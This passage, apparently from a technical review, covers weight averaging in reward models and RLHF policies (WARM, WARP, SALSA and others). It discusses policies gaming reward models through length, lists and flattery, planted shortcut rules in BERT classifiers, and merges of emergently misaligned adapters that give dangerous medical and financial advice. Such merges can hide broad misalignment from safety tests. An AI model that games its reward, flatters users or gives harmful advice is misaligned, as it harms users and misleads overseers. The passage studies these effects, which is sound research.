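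The best policy was trained for 3,500 steps with an average of six reward models. It won 99.8% of comparisons with the model before reinforcement learning, and 79.4% against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further but did not improve the peak, possibly because the last four were less accurate.

The language model that judged these comparisons had also labelled the preference data. If it rated long summaries higher, the training data, the reward models and the win rates would all share that bias. The 79.4% win rate is good evidence that WARM captured this judge's preferences better than a single reward model did, but it doesn't tell us whether the policy learned the judge's biases.

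### Errors that every reward model learns

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that if each reward model relies mainly on summary length, WARM is likely to do the same. Swapped labels test a different kind of error. They follow no pattern, so different runs memorise different ones even when trained on the same data. By contrast, a preference for length is a simple rule that helps predict many of the labels, and every run can learn it.

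Eisenstein and colleagues studied such shared errors with score ensembles. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but when each picked the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

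This variety made ensembles better. In one best-of-N test on summaries, the outputs chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models from one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and an ensemble from five pretraining runs reached 90%. WARM can't easily combine reward models from different pretraining runs, because plain weight averaging needs shared pretraining, which also makes the models' errors more alike.

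Even reward models from five separate pretraining runs shared errors. The doubling in summary length occurred with an ensemble of such models. On a helpfulness task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after training with the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. A model trained for factual accuracy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can lead the policy to answers far from the training data, where all the reward models make the same mistake. The experiments averaged the reward models' scores rather than their weights, but an error present in every model should remain either way.

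Shared errors can also come from the base model. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two open model families, with the same preference data and settings. They then used each reward model to score every possible reply to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Llama reward models tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma reward models favoured words about love and relationships. Training on about 77,000 preference pairs narrowed this gap early on but did not close it. Training on around 100,000 pairs or more largely removed it, though both families still differed from reward models based on Qwen. The study did not test averaging, but all the reward models in a weight average come from one base model, so they would probably share its leaning. A score ensemble could include reward models from several families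 whose leanings partly offset each other.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a direct test of WARM. The preference data covered answers in which higher quality was correlated with an unwanted bias. Raters chose the better answers, so the data also favoured the bias. Training against the averaged reward model improved the answers but also amplified the bias.

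Other researchers try to remove the error itself. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, report that reward models still often overfit to length and an overly agreeable tone. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the answer, assuming that padding and flattery carry little information about the question. The decoder distinguished original answers from stylistic rewrites in 87.7% of cases. Adding its signal to reward-model training raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 83.22% to 86.83%.

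*HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models for reward hacking and found severe failures in some categories. Its method, which needs no further training, identifies directions in a model's internal values that correspond to known hacks, then removes the part of the scoring layer that points along them. This can work on an error that every reward model shares, but the developer must already have examples of it.

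### Later comparisons and production use

A 2025 study found less benefit from averaging. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reinforcement learning, collecting new preferences on the latest policy's answers each time. A large reward model stood in for human raters. The researchers compared four ways of using the results of earlier rounds:

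- averaging the weights of all the reward models so far;
- averaging their scores;
- using only the latest reward model;
- training a new reward model on the pooled data from all rounds.

The two kinds of average performed about equally and did not clearly beat the latest reward model alone. Pooling the data worked best. These results do not directly contradict WARM, because the averaged models came from different data and the reward models had only 70 million weights in the main comparison. The reward models also started with a randomly initialised scoring layer, which Ramé and colleagues avoided to make their models easier to average.

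Averaging reward models from different rounds can also dilute a correction. If the first three models give extra points for padding and the fourth has learned not to, the average of their scores keeps three-quarters of the bonus. Training one reward model on the pooled data lets it learn from the examples that exposed the problem.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) created variety within a single reward model. They copied parts of its layers into eight "experts", trained them on preference data and merged them back into one network. One expert, active on every input, had a weight of 0.75 in the merge, and the other seven shared the rest. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, the versions that activated four or six of those seven experts per token generally did better than a WARM average of three reward models and score ensembles of four. Their scores from a larger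 reward model still peaked and then fell. That larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it too could miss a shared bias. Fu and Xue note that ensembles and WARM remain vulnerable when their reward models have similar biases.

Developers have nevertheless adopted the method. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with improved versions of WARM and WARP, a related method for averaging policies. The reward models were trained on human feedback, while rewards for code and mathematics came from running the code and checking the answers. These checks do not depend on a rater's taste, so biases shared by the reward models matter most for open-ended answers.

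*Compass-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an average of four reward models trained from Qwen2.5-14B. The four models differed in learning rate, learning-rate schedule and whether they trained for one or two epochs. The team chose its final reward model using RewardBench and its own best-of-N tests, which focused on mathematics.

### Merging reward models with specialists

A reward model that scores conversation well may score mathematics poorly, and expert preference labels are expensive. *DogeRM* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore merged a general reward model with language models fine-tuned on mathematics or code, all from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base. The merge was a weighted average, with 0.35 on the specialist and 0.65 on the reward model, except in the scoring layer, which came entirely from the reward model.

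The table shows how often each version gave the better of two answers the higher score on RewardBench.

| Type of answer | Reward model alone | Merged with MAmmoTH (mathematics) | Merged with a code model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 68.2% | 85.2% | 71.8% |
| Code | 78.9% | 84.1% | 84.3% |
| Chat | 95.8% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 47.6% | 44.7% | 45.6% |
| Safety | 44.6% | 43.8% | 43.9% |

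The merges improved the intended skills without any new preference data. In a best-of-16 test on school mathematics, merging with a mathematics model raised accuracy from 35.3% to between 40.5% and 40.7%. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) extends the idea to models that also process images, using linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE.

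Merging with a specialist does not necessarily weaken a bias in the original reward model. Giving the specialist a weight of 0.35 may reduce the points for length or flattery, but it can also reduce the points for quality. On the code comparisons, the gap between the scores of good and bad answers shrank steadily as the specialist's weight increased. If the points for bias and quality shrink by the same proportion, the bias is as large relative to quality as before.

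Lin and colleagues state that their method does not remove biases already in the reward model. The original reward model did worse than guessing on difficult chat and safety, and both merged models did slightly worse than the original. The researchers did not use the merged models for reinforcement learning, so their results do not show which habits a policy would learn from these scores.

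## Averaging policies over repeated rounds: WARP

Several of the researchers behind WARM developed WARP ("weight averaged rewarded policies") at Google DeepMind. WARP averages language models trained on a reward model's scores and starts a new round of training from the result, so a small shift that survives every merge can add up over the rounds.

### Reward against drift

Written out, the penalised objective from the previous section is

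E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_anchor(· | x)),

where the anchor is usually the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning started. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_anchor(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is large when the policy often gives answers that the anchor would rarely give.

The flattery bonus from the previous section shows how the penalty works. With a bonus of 0.5 and β = 0.1, raising the rate of flattery from 1.8% to 73% adds 0.36 to the average reward and 0.24 to the penalty. Raising it further to 95% would add another 0.11 to the reward but another 0.13 to the penalty, so reward minus penalty is highest at 73%. The penalty also limits useful changes in the same way.

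In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) observed both problems when they trained Gemma 7B on conversation prompts. Without a penalty, the divergence reached 200 nats after about 1,000 steps, and they stopped the run. With a fixed anchor and β = 0.1, the reward soon levelled off at about −0.62. With β = 0.01, it reached about −0.46. They therefore judge a method by how much reward it achieves at a given divergence from the fine-tuned model. That divergence measures the total change in the answers, so two policies with the same divergence can have acquired different traits.

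### A moving anchor

WARP's first step replaces the fixed anchor with an exponential moving average of the policy's own weights. After every training step,

θ_anchor ← (1 − μ) θ_anchor + μ θ, with μ = 0.01.

If the policy moves at a steady pace, this anchor stays about 100 steps behind it. The starting model's share of the anchor falls to 37% after 100 steps and below 1% after 500. The penalty therefore mainly limits how fast the policy moves and hardly limits how far it goes over 9,000 steps.

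The policy with the moving anchor achieved more reward at a given divergence than those with fixed anchors. Ramé and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the gradual loosening of the penalty and partly to the quality of the averaged weights, which in tests with fixed anchors performed at least as well as the policy's current weights. Halving μ or doubling β slightly improved the trade-off between reward and divergence but slowed training.

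A moving anchor removes the limit on how far an unintended trait can grow. With a fixed anchor, the flattery bonus raises the log-odds of flattery by at most 5, which brings the rate to 73%. A moving anchor soon flatters more too, and the optimum is then 5 above the anchor's new log-odds. As long as flattery earns reward, the policy can keep drifting until nearly every answer flatters.

### Merging separately trained policies

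In the second step, WARP merges policies trained separately from the same starting point, each with its own moving anchor. The main experiments merged two policies, which differed only in the order of their prompts. Ramé and colleagues used SLERP to combine the two policies' task vectors separately for each of the model's 28 layers. These vectors were close to orthogonal, whereas earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found angles of 40° to 80°. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning separates the policies more because each learns from its own answers.

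The merged policy earned more reward than either source, at a slightly higher divergence. Linear averaging mainly reduced the divergence and added less reward. SLERP on the full weights performed much like a linear average, as expected given the small angle between them. Averaging four late checkpoints of a single run did not help, so the benefit seems to depend on merging separate runs.

Because the task vectors are nearly orthogonal, an equal SLERP merge keeps about 71% of a weight change found in only one policy and makes a change found in both about 41% larger.

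When there are more than two policies, the order in which they are merged matters. Ramé and colleagues merged up to five by adding one at a time, with an interpolation coefficient of 1/m for the m-th policy. If all five task vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the first two policies end up with coefficients of 0.54 and the others with 0.44, 0.36 and 0.31, whereas a linear average would give each 0.2. A trait in the first policy therefore gets about 1.7 times the weight of one in the last, although the procedure is meant to weight all five equally. The researchers found that reward and divergence varied little between repeated merges, but a particular trait could still vary more.

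### Interpolating back towards the start

The third step moves the merged policy part of the way back to the model that began the round:

θ_next = (1 − η) θ_start + η θ_merged.

Ramé and colleagues usually set η = 0.3, which keeps 30% of every weight change, whether intended or not. As η fell, the divergence fell almost in proportion, while the reward fell more slowly. The interpolated models therefore had a better trade-off between reward and divergence than the policies saved during training.

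As in the earlier log-odds examples, a strongly held habit fades more slowly than the weight changes behind it. A habit whose log-odds rose from −4 to +10 in training still appears in 55% of answers at η = 0.3. This case also violates the paper's theoretical bound, under which interpolation cuts divergence to at most η times its original value. The divergence from this habit falls from about 4.02 to 1.53 nats, which is above the bound of 1.21. The proof treats a mixture of logits as a mixture of probabilities, and the two differ for strongly held habits.

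The interpolated model is the starting point for the next round, so both policies in that round inherit whatever remains of a trait, as Cohere's second set of specialists would.

### How a trait accumulates

A simple linear model shows what repetition does. Let s be the shift in a trait's log-odds since the first round began. Assume that:

- shifts in log-odds are proportional to the weight changes behind them;
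- every policy gains the same shift d in each round;
- the merge keeps a shared shift at full size, as linear averaging does.

After one round,

s_new = (1 − η)s + η(s + d) = s + ηd,

so after T rounds the shift is Tηd. Interpolation slows the drift but doesn't stop it. With η = 0.3, five rounds produce a shift of 1.5d, more than one full round of training without interpolation. With SLERP and orthogonal task vectors, each round adds 1.41ηd instead, and five rounds give 2.1d.

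A trait that arises once, in one of two policies, enters the merged model at αηd, where α is that policy's mixing weight. With α = 0.5 and η = 0.3, this is 0.15d. If later training neither rewards nor penalises the trait, it stays at that level.

The table applies these formulas to a trait that starts at log-odds of −4 and gains d = 4 per round. Without interpolation, one round would raise it from 1.8% of answers to 50%. The third column uses SLERP, and the others use a linear average. In the fourth column, every round ends by interpolating towards the original fine-tuned model instead of the model that began the round.

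| After round | Shared drift | Shared drift, SLERP | Shared drift, back towards original | Lone trait from round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 9.1% | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 17% | 35% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 40% | 75% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 69% | 94% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 88% | 99% | 9.2% | 3.2% |

Repeating the first round's shift in log-odds four times makes flattery the normal response, but a developer who found it in 5.7% of answers after that round might consider the increase harmless.

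Interpolating towards the original model bounds the drift. The update becomes s_new = η(s + d), so s can never exceed ηd/(1 − η), or 0.43d at η = 0.3. A shift that training adds in only one round shrinks to 30% of its previous size in every later round. Ramé and colleagues compared the two targets and found similar trade-offs between reward and divergence. They chose the model from the start of each round because it let them keep η constant while the policies moved steadily further from the original. That steady movement also lets an unintended shift accumulate.

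The lone trait would rise above 3.2% if the reward favoured it, because both policies would produce it from the second round on and training could strengthen it in both. If each policy gained d per round from that point, the trait would reach 80% after round five. Correction is also slow, because interpolation keeps only 30% of a corrective change. For one round to undo the lone trait's shift of 0.6, both policies would have to shift by −2.

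The weakest assumption is that d is constant. WARP's rounds lasted 9,000, 7,000, 7,000, 5,000 and 5,000 steps. If the shift per round is proportional to the number of steps, the total shift under linear averaging is 1.1d and the final rate is 60%. The reward for a habit can also shrink once the habit is common, or turn into a penalty when it becomes excessive. However, a developer may release a model before the last interpolation. In the constant-d example with linear averaging, the merged policy of round five has a shift of 2.2d and shows the trait in 99% of answers.

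### What five rounds produced

The reward at a given divergence improved in every round, though by less in the later ones. Ramé and colleagues also compared the policies' answers with those of three open models from Mistral. Scores for each comparison ranged from −1.5, when the policy's answer was much worse, to 1.5, when it was much better.

| Policy | Mistral 7B v1 | Mistral 7B v2 | Mixtral 8x7B |
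|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, release 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Moving anchor only | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Preferences stopped improving after the third round, although the reward continued to rise. In later rounds, the policy may have increasingly exploited errors in the reward model, which the researchers consider accurate only at low divergence, or the reward may have risen too little to affect the comparisons. Skills had not suffered by the third round. The policy scored 66.8 on school mathematics, compared with 55.6 for Gemma 1.1, and also outscored it on the other five benchmarks.

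The paper measured one unintended disposition, the tendency to write long answers. Length increased with divergence, and third-round policies wrote longer answers than first-round policies at the same divergence. The direction of this difference fits the accumulation model. It also shows that a developer can't keep a habit from changing just by holding divergence constant. Some of the later rounds' extra reward may have come from the extra length, because reward models often score longer answers higher.

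The researchers then trained a policy with a penalty of 0.0005 per unit of length. Its answers became much shorter, and merging it with an unpenalised policy reduced the length bias and improved the trade-off between reward and divergence. So a developer who knows about a habit can weaken it in the merged model by training one of the policies against it. Training the policies on different prompt orders would not have the same effect, since both would learn from the same reward.

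A second side effect was that answers to the same prompt became more alike as divergence increased. Ramé and colleagues write that repeated training of this kind would need a safety assessment in each iteration, but they did not test flattery, refusal or similar traits.

### Merging at every training step

Other methods also use averaged weights during training, though most of their evaluations cover only rewards and task scores. An exception is *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* by Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), who began by observing that preference training can damage other skills. Merging the trained model with its fine-tuned starting point once, at the end of training, recovered some of those skills but often reduced the preference gains.

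Their optimisers merge at every step instead. In the version called OnDARE, the update is

θ ← θ + (1 − a) F(Δ) + a F(τ_SFT),

where Δ is the ordinary training step, τ_SFT is the change that supervised fine-tuning made to the base model, and F sets a random share of the entries to zero. The weight a is tiny. Average benchmark scores were best at a = 5 × 10⁻⁷, so 1,000 steps add back at most 0.05% of the fine-tuning change. A trait from supervised fine-tuning lies in the same direction and gets the same small push, while a trait from preference training does not. The related OnTIES also compares signs and drops the smaller entry when the two changes disagree.

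Lu and colleagues tested the optimisers mainly with DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs. On an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, OnDARE scored 1.3 points higher than ordinary training on the benchmark average and 1.57 higher on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers. They also scored how well models avoided unwanted switching between languages, with higher scores being better. On Qwen1.5-7B, ordinary preference training lowered this score from 75.0 to 71.7, while OnDARE raised it to 75.8. One-off merges recovered between 0.8 and 5.3 points of the language score, but all lowered the AlpacaEval score.

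### Averaging the reference model

A developer can also leave the policy unmerged and use averaging only to build the reference model, which the policy is penalized for drifting from. In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two copies of a model with different random seeds. They started the policy from one copy and penalized its divergence from the average of both. They trained three models with 2 to 7 billion weights using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

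With ties counted as half a win, SALSA won between 50.7% and 57.2% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. The highest figure comes from 37 wins, 14 losses and 109 ties. A penalty that instead averaged the divergences from the two separate copies did not beat PPO, so averaging the weights mattered.

If only the policy's starting copy has a trait, the averaged reference has a weaker form of it, so the penalty pulls the policy away from the trait. This pull disappears if both copies have the trait. SALSA also used a much weaker penalty, with an initial β of 0.01 instead of 0.2. At the optimum, the flattery bonus of 0.5 would add 50 log-odds instead of 2.5. Real training stops long before that point, but the weaker penalty still allows habits that the reward favours to grow much stronger.

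The penalty can itself create a habit. When Chegini and colleagues set its coefficient, β, high, SALSA's answers tended to become empty, because an empty answer has zero divergence from any reference. At the low β setting, ordinary PPO produced gibberish while SALSA reached its best win rate. The evaluation covered only rewards and win rates, so we can't tell whether other habits changed.

Ordinary iterative DPO uses the latest policy as the reference for the next round, so an error learned in one round affects the next. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) instead uses a weighted average of the current and past policies, with weights learned from preference data. An added term discourages concentrating the weight on a single policy.

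The experiment ran three rounds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with 10% of the preference labels swapped at random. A language model judged how often each policy's responses beat those of the fine-tuned model.

| Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Equal average of policies | 56.8% | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| Learned average of policies | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |

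The learned average did not prevent a decline when half the labels were swapped. Its win rate was 50.1% in round three, compared with 49.0% for ordinary DPO.

When a trait grows each round, an averaged reference shows less of it than the latest policy does. If the trait has shifted by d after round one and 2d after round two, an equal average of those two policies has a shift of 1.5d, so a penalty for moving away from the average resists the trait more than a penalty for moving away from the latest policy would. Learned weights can remove this benefit, because if the preference data favours flattery, the learning procedure can give more weight to the policies that flatter most. As in the WARM experiments, random label swaps don't test for such a consistent bias. Fu and Xue measured win rates and rewards, and left safety to future work.

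### Merged checkpoints as a teacher

*GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses past checkpoints to teach a model that acts on images. After each update, it uses TIES to merge the earlier checkpoints into a teacher. The teacher then guides the current model's reasoning, either through example text or through a reward for giving each token a probability similar to the teacher's.

In a card game where players combine numbers to make 24, the version based on probabilities succeeded in 53.5% of attempts. Training with GPT-4o as the teacher reached 44.5%, and reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 3.5%. In simulated household tasks, the merged teacher was about as good as GPT-4o (15% against 16%). It also roughly halved training time in both settings.

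If a trait grows by d with each update, a plain average of ten checkpoints has a shift of 5.5d, while the latest checkpoint has 10d. A teacher averaged this way would hold back a recent habit but pass on one that was present from the beginning. The teacher also directly guides only the reasoning text, because guiding the actions as well limited exploration and gave worse results. It would therefore do little to directly counter a habit that shows only in the model's actions. The merged teacher prevented the repetitive, incoherent reasoning that developed when the model trained without a teacher, but the scores Wei and colleagues report cover only task success, returns and cost.

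## Traits shared by all branches and traits found in one

Averaging should preserve traits that every branch has and weaken traits that only one has. Researchers have tested this by giving models measurable traits and looking for them after a merge. The prediction largely held in 2023 tests on small text classifiers and in 2026 tests on language models that give harmful advice. But a merged model that the city of Rio de Janeiro released in June 2026 reportedly kept giving the name of one of its two source models as its own, though that model made up only about 60% of the merge.

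### Classifiers with planted shortcuts

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) trained copies of BERT to label sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, and taught each copy a different false rule. In part of the training data, about a fifth the size of the rest, they inserted made-up tokens that determined the label. Under the single-token rule, a sentence containing token 0 counted as negative and one containing token 1 as positive, regardless of the reviewer's opinion. Under the ordered-pair rule, the label depended on which of the two tokens came first. The remaining sentences kept their true labels, and a quarter of them contained a random token, so a model could not do well by looking at the tokens alone. They trained each model until it followed its rule on more than 95% of held-out examples.

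The researchers then tested models on the straight line between two of these classifiers. The model midway between an ordered-pair model and one with a different rule had lost both shortcuts, while accuracy on ordinary reviews held steady and sometimes exceeded that of both originals. An average of six models with one shortcut each scored close to chance on all six shortcuts and did significantly better on ordinary reviews than the individual models. A single model trained on all six data sets at once kept most of the shortcuts.

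Zaman and colleagues tested whether averaging removes shortcuts simply because they are shallow or artificial. They trained two models that shared one shortcut and each had another of its own. The averaged model kept the shared shortcut, with a small drop in accuracy, and lost the other two. So whether a shortcut survived depended on whether both models had learned it.

Another pair shows that two models can share a behaviour without sharing the rule behind it. The token-in-context rule works like the single-token rule but applies only if a third token is also present. A model with the single-token rule therefore gives the expected answer on every token-in-context example, and both models scored perfectly on that test. Accuracy on the shortcut tests still dropped partway along the line between the two models' weights. The researchers attribute the drop to one rule replacing the other, with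 the two hardly ever working together. A developer who finds flattery in every branch can't be sure it will survive merging at full strength, because different rules may produce it in different branches.

### Do shared traits use the same weights?

To explain these results, Zaman and colleagues estimated which weights each behaviour depends on. They used the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to a weight:

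Fⱼ = (1/N) Σ (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over N test sentences. They scaled each model's values to add up to 1 and compared the two sets. Their measure of overlap simplifies to

overlap = Σⱼ √(F_Aⱼ · F_Bⱼ).

The overlap score is 1 if two models depend on the same weights to the same degree, and 0 if no weight matters to both. The test used 200 sentences. To isolate a shortcut, the researchers reversed every label and inserted tokens that pointed to the reversed label, so that only the shortcut led to the expected answer.

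The overlap was 0.81 in one pair of models and 0.77 in another for the ordinary task, which both models in each pair had learned. It was 0.69 and 0.68 for the shortcuts, which differed within each pair. Zaman and colleagues conclude that models use similar weights for shared knowledge and distinct weights for unshared knowledge.

The figures support a weaker claim. An overlap of 0.69 means that the two shortcuts depended largely on the same weights. Averaging preserves a change when both models move a weight in the same direction, but a high overlap does not show that they did, because squaring the derivative removes its sign. Even if two shortcuts used entirely separate weights, an equal merge would keep half of each change, so the shortcuts could vanish only if half was too little to produce them or if other changes interfered.

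### Bias and memorised text

The same study tested traits closer to those of real models. It used PAN16, a collection of tweets that records each author's age and gender. In one training set, men wrote 80% of the tweets with a positive label and women wrote 80% of those with a negative label, while ages were balanced. A second set had the same imbalance between young and old authors. BERT classifiers learned a gender bias from the first set and an age bias from the second.

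Merging the two models reduced the difference in predictions between age groups from 0.185 to 0.063, and between men and women from 0.122 to 0.047. The merges therefore retained 34% of the age bias and 39% of the gender bias. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. The figures come from two different merges, because the researchers chose a mixing weight for each bias separately. The age-biased model had a weight of 0.3 in the first merge, and the gender-biased model had a weight of 0.6 in the second.

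Training one model on both sets was more accurate than merging (89.4% against about 87%) and reduced the gender gap further, to 0.033, but left a larger age gap of 0.099. Pooling weakens the correlation in the training data. For example, if men wrote 80% of the positive tweets in one set and 50% in an equally large set, they wrote 65% of those in the pooled set. Pooling does not weaken a rule tied to a unique token, which explains why it had so little effect on the planted shortcuts.

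Memorisation is a finer measure of what remains after merging. Zaman and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news passages each, 1,000 of which were shared by all copies. Their memorisation score is roughly a model's perplexity on a text divided by the original GPT-2's perplexity on it, so a lower score means stronger memorisation.

| Models averaged | Text that one model saw | Text that all models saw |
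|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

This is the predicted pattern, and it allows a rough check of whether averaging weights resembles averaging logits. Averaging logits gives each text at least the geometric mean of the branches' probabilities, because rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 can only raise them. The other models scored about 1.5 on text they had not seen, so the merged scores should be no higher than about 0.57, 0.79 and 0.92 for two, three and four models. The measured scores are lower, at 0.48, 0.66 and 0.76. On the common text, the merged scores are slightly above the branches' 0.22, so the approximation is not exact.

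The average of three models scored 0.66 on the memorised text, where a model that never saw the text would score 1. This score understates how much the averaged model remembered, because training had made all the models worse at unfamiliar news. Its perplexity on new articles was about 1.3 times GPT-2's, so the memorised text was about twice as predictable to it as comparable text it had never seen. Someone trying to find out whether a document was in one branch's training data would still have a clear signal.

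Zaman and colleagues tested only BERT and GPT-2 and used only weighted averages. Most of the traits they studied were labels or text that the models learned directly. A disposition that appears as a side effect of training might behave differently.

### Measuring emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is such a side effect. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and other researchers then released small models that show it. Zhou and Rodolà used four of these models in their main merging experiments. Two were trained to give bad medical advice and two to give risky financial advice. Each pair had one model based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and one based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These models suit the question well because each has a behaviour that its makers trained directly and a broader one that they did not.

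All four are LoRA adapters, and each merge is a weighted average of two adapters' changes:

ΔW = α ΔW_misaligned + (1 − α) ΔW_partner.

In the main experiments, the researchers first rescaled each of the partner adapter's weight matrices to the same norm (length) as the corresponding matrix in the misaligned adapter. Without this norm matching, the effect of a mixing weight of 0.5 could vary widely between partners, since one adapter may have changed the weights ten times as much as another.

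Zhou and Rodolà measured broad misalignment with eight general questions, on subjects such as boredom, quick money and ruling the world. To measure the narrow behaviour, they adapted the same eight questions to the adapter's field, so that the question about quick money, for instance, came from a doctor or a financial adviser. The medical set already existed, and they wrote the financial one to match.

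A language model judged every answer for alignment and coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers with an alignment score below a cutoff, and the unmodified base models scored zero on both sets. The judge agreed well with a second model from another developer on 621 answers (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79) and with one human on 62 answers (κ = 0.80), so a serious judging error is unlikely. However, the eight kinds of question are a small sample of what users ask.

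### Two misaligned adapters, or one and a harmless partner

Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical adapter with the financial one on each base model. Each adapter had learned a different kind of bad advice, but both were broadly misaligned. They compared this merge with a merge of one misaligned adapter and a harmless one trained on an unrelated task. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained after each merge.

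| α | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

When both adapters were misaligned, the merged model kept 83% to 96% of the behaviour at every mixing weight. The baseline here is slightly different: the weighted average of the two adapters' own rates. The percentages rise and fall without a trend, as expected from sampling noise with about 480 answers per setting. All of them are below 100%, which fits the small drop that Zaman and colleagues saw in their shared shortcut.

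The misaligned adapters probably push the base model in similar ways. Zhou and Rodolà cite earlier work which found that misalignment in such models converges on one direction in the activations, the values that layers pass to one another. If both adapters move the model along that direction, averaging them preserves most of the movement, even though their training examples came from different fields.

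With a harmless partner, the behaviour had almost disappeared by α = 0.5, and the decline accelerated as α fell. On Qwen, lowering α from 0.9 to 0.8 removed about a fifth of the remaining misalignment, and the next three steps removed 40%, 73% and 90% of what was left at each step. This drop was sharper than in the simple log-odds model, in which each step removes about the same fraction once a behaviour is rare. The individual figures are approximate, since a linear merge on Qwen at α = 0.75 gave 51% in this experiment but 36% in the same researchers' comparison of merging rules.

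### The broad behaviour faded before the narrow one

Merging also weakened the narrow behaviour, the bad advice that the adapters had learned directly, but more slowly than it weakened the broad behaviour. When the medical Qwen adapter was merged with a harmless one, the gap in retention between the two behaviours was 8 points at α = 0.9. At α = 0.6, 37% of the narrow behaviour and 10% of the broad behaviour remained, a gap of 27 points.

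Zhou and Rodolà tested seven mixing weights on each of the four adapters, with about 1,400 coherent answers per setting. The narrow behaviour was retained significantly more than the broad behaviour in 22 of the 28 cases, and the reverse never occurred. Most of the unclear cases were at α = 0.9, where neither behaviour had faded much, or at low α, where both had nearly gone. Before looking at the gaps in retention, Zhou and Rodolà defined a range in which a merge would still be useful, with at least half of the trained behaviour left on average. The gap was significant in 11 of the 16 cases in this range.

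They then tried to make the gap disappear:

- On Llama, they replaced the harmless partner with a mathematics adapter and with a retrieval adapter. Including the original partner's results, the gap was significant in 44 of 56 cases and never reversed.
- They moved the judge's cutoffs for alignment and coherence. Between 19 and 22 of the original 28 cases stayed significant, again with no reversals.
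- They used a partner made of random numbers. At α = 0.75, the medical adapters kept 38% of the broad behaviour on Qwen and 36% on Llama, compared with 67% and 56% of the narrow one. (The table's caption gives an equal mix, but its rows give this weight.)

A harmless adapter can weaken misalignment without having learned to resist it. The random adapter had learned nothing about good conduct, but it weakened misalignment about as much as the trained adapter did at the same weight. The trained adapter left misalignment at 51% on Qwen and 30% on Llama.

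A developer who merges a suspicious adapter with a harmless one and then tests the model's safety with general questions may find almost no misalignment, even though the model still gives a good deal of dangerous medical advice. The broad misalignment that would have alerted the developer disappears first. Zhou and Rodolà warn that such a merge looks safer than it is.

### Redundancy, or a weaker starting point?

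The researchers attribute the difference to redundancy, with more of the adapter's entries able to support the narrow behaviour independently. They ruled out the idea that merging erases many tiny weight changes that the broad behaviour depends on. Keeping only the largest half of the Qwen adapter's entries preserved 88% of the broad behaviour and 94% of the narrow one, while keeping a random half preserved 1% and 7%, respectively.

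A further test used no merge partner and instead kept random subsets of the entries at five densities, with three random seeds on each of the two base models. More of the narrow behaviour than the broad behaviour remained in all 30 cases, and the difference was significant in 24. With 60% of the entries left, about 30% of the narrow behaviour remained on Qwen and 20% on Llama, while the broad behaviour never exceeded about 10%. The order in which the behaviours fade therefore doesn't depend on the merge partner.

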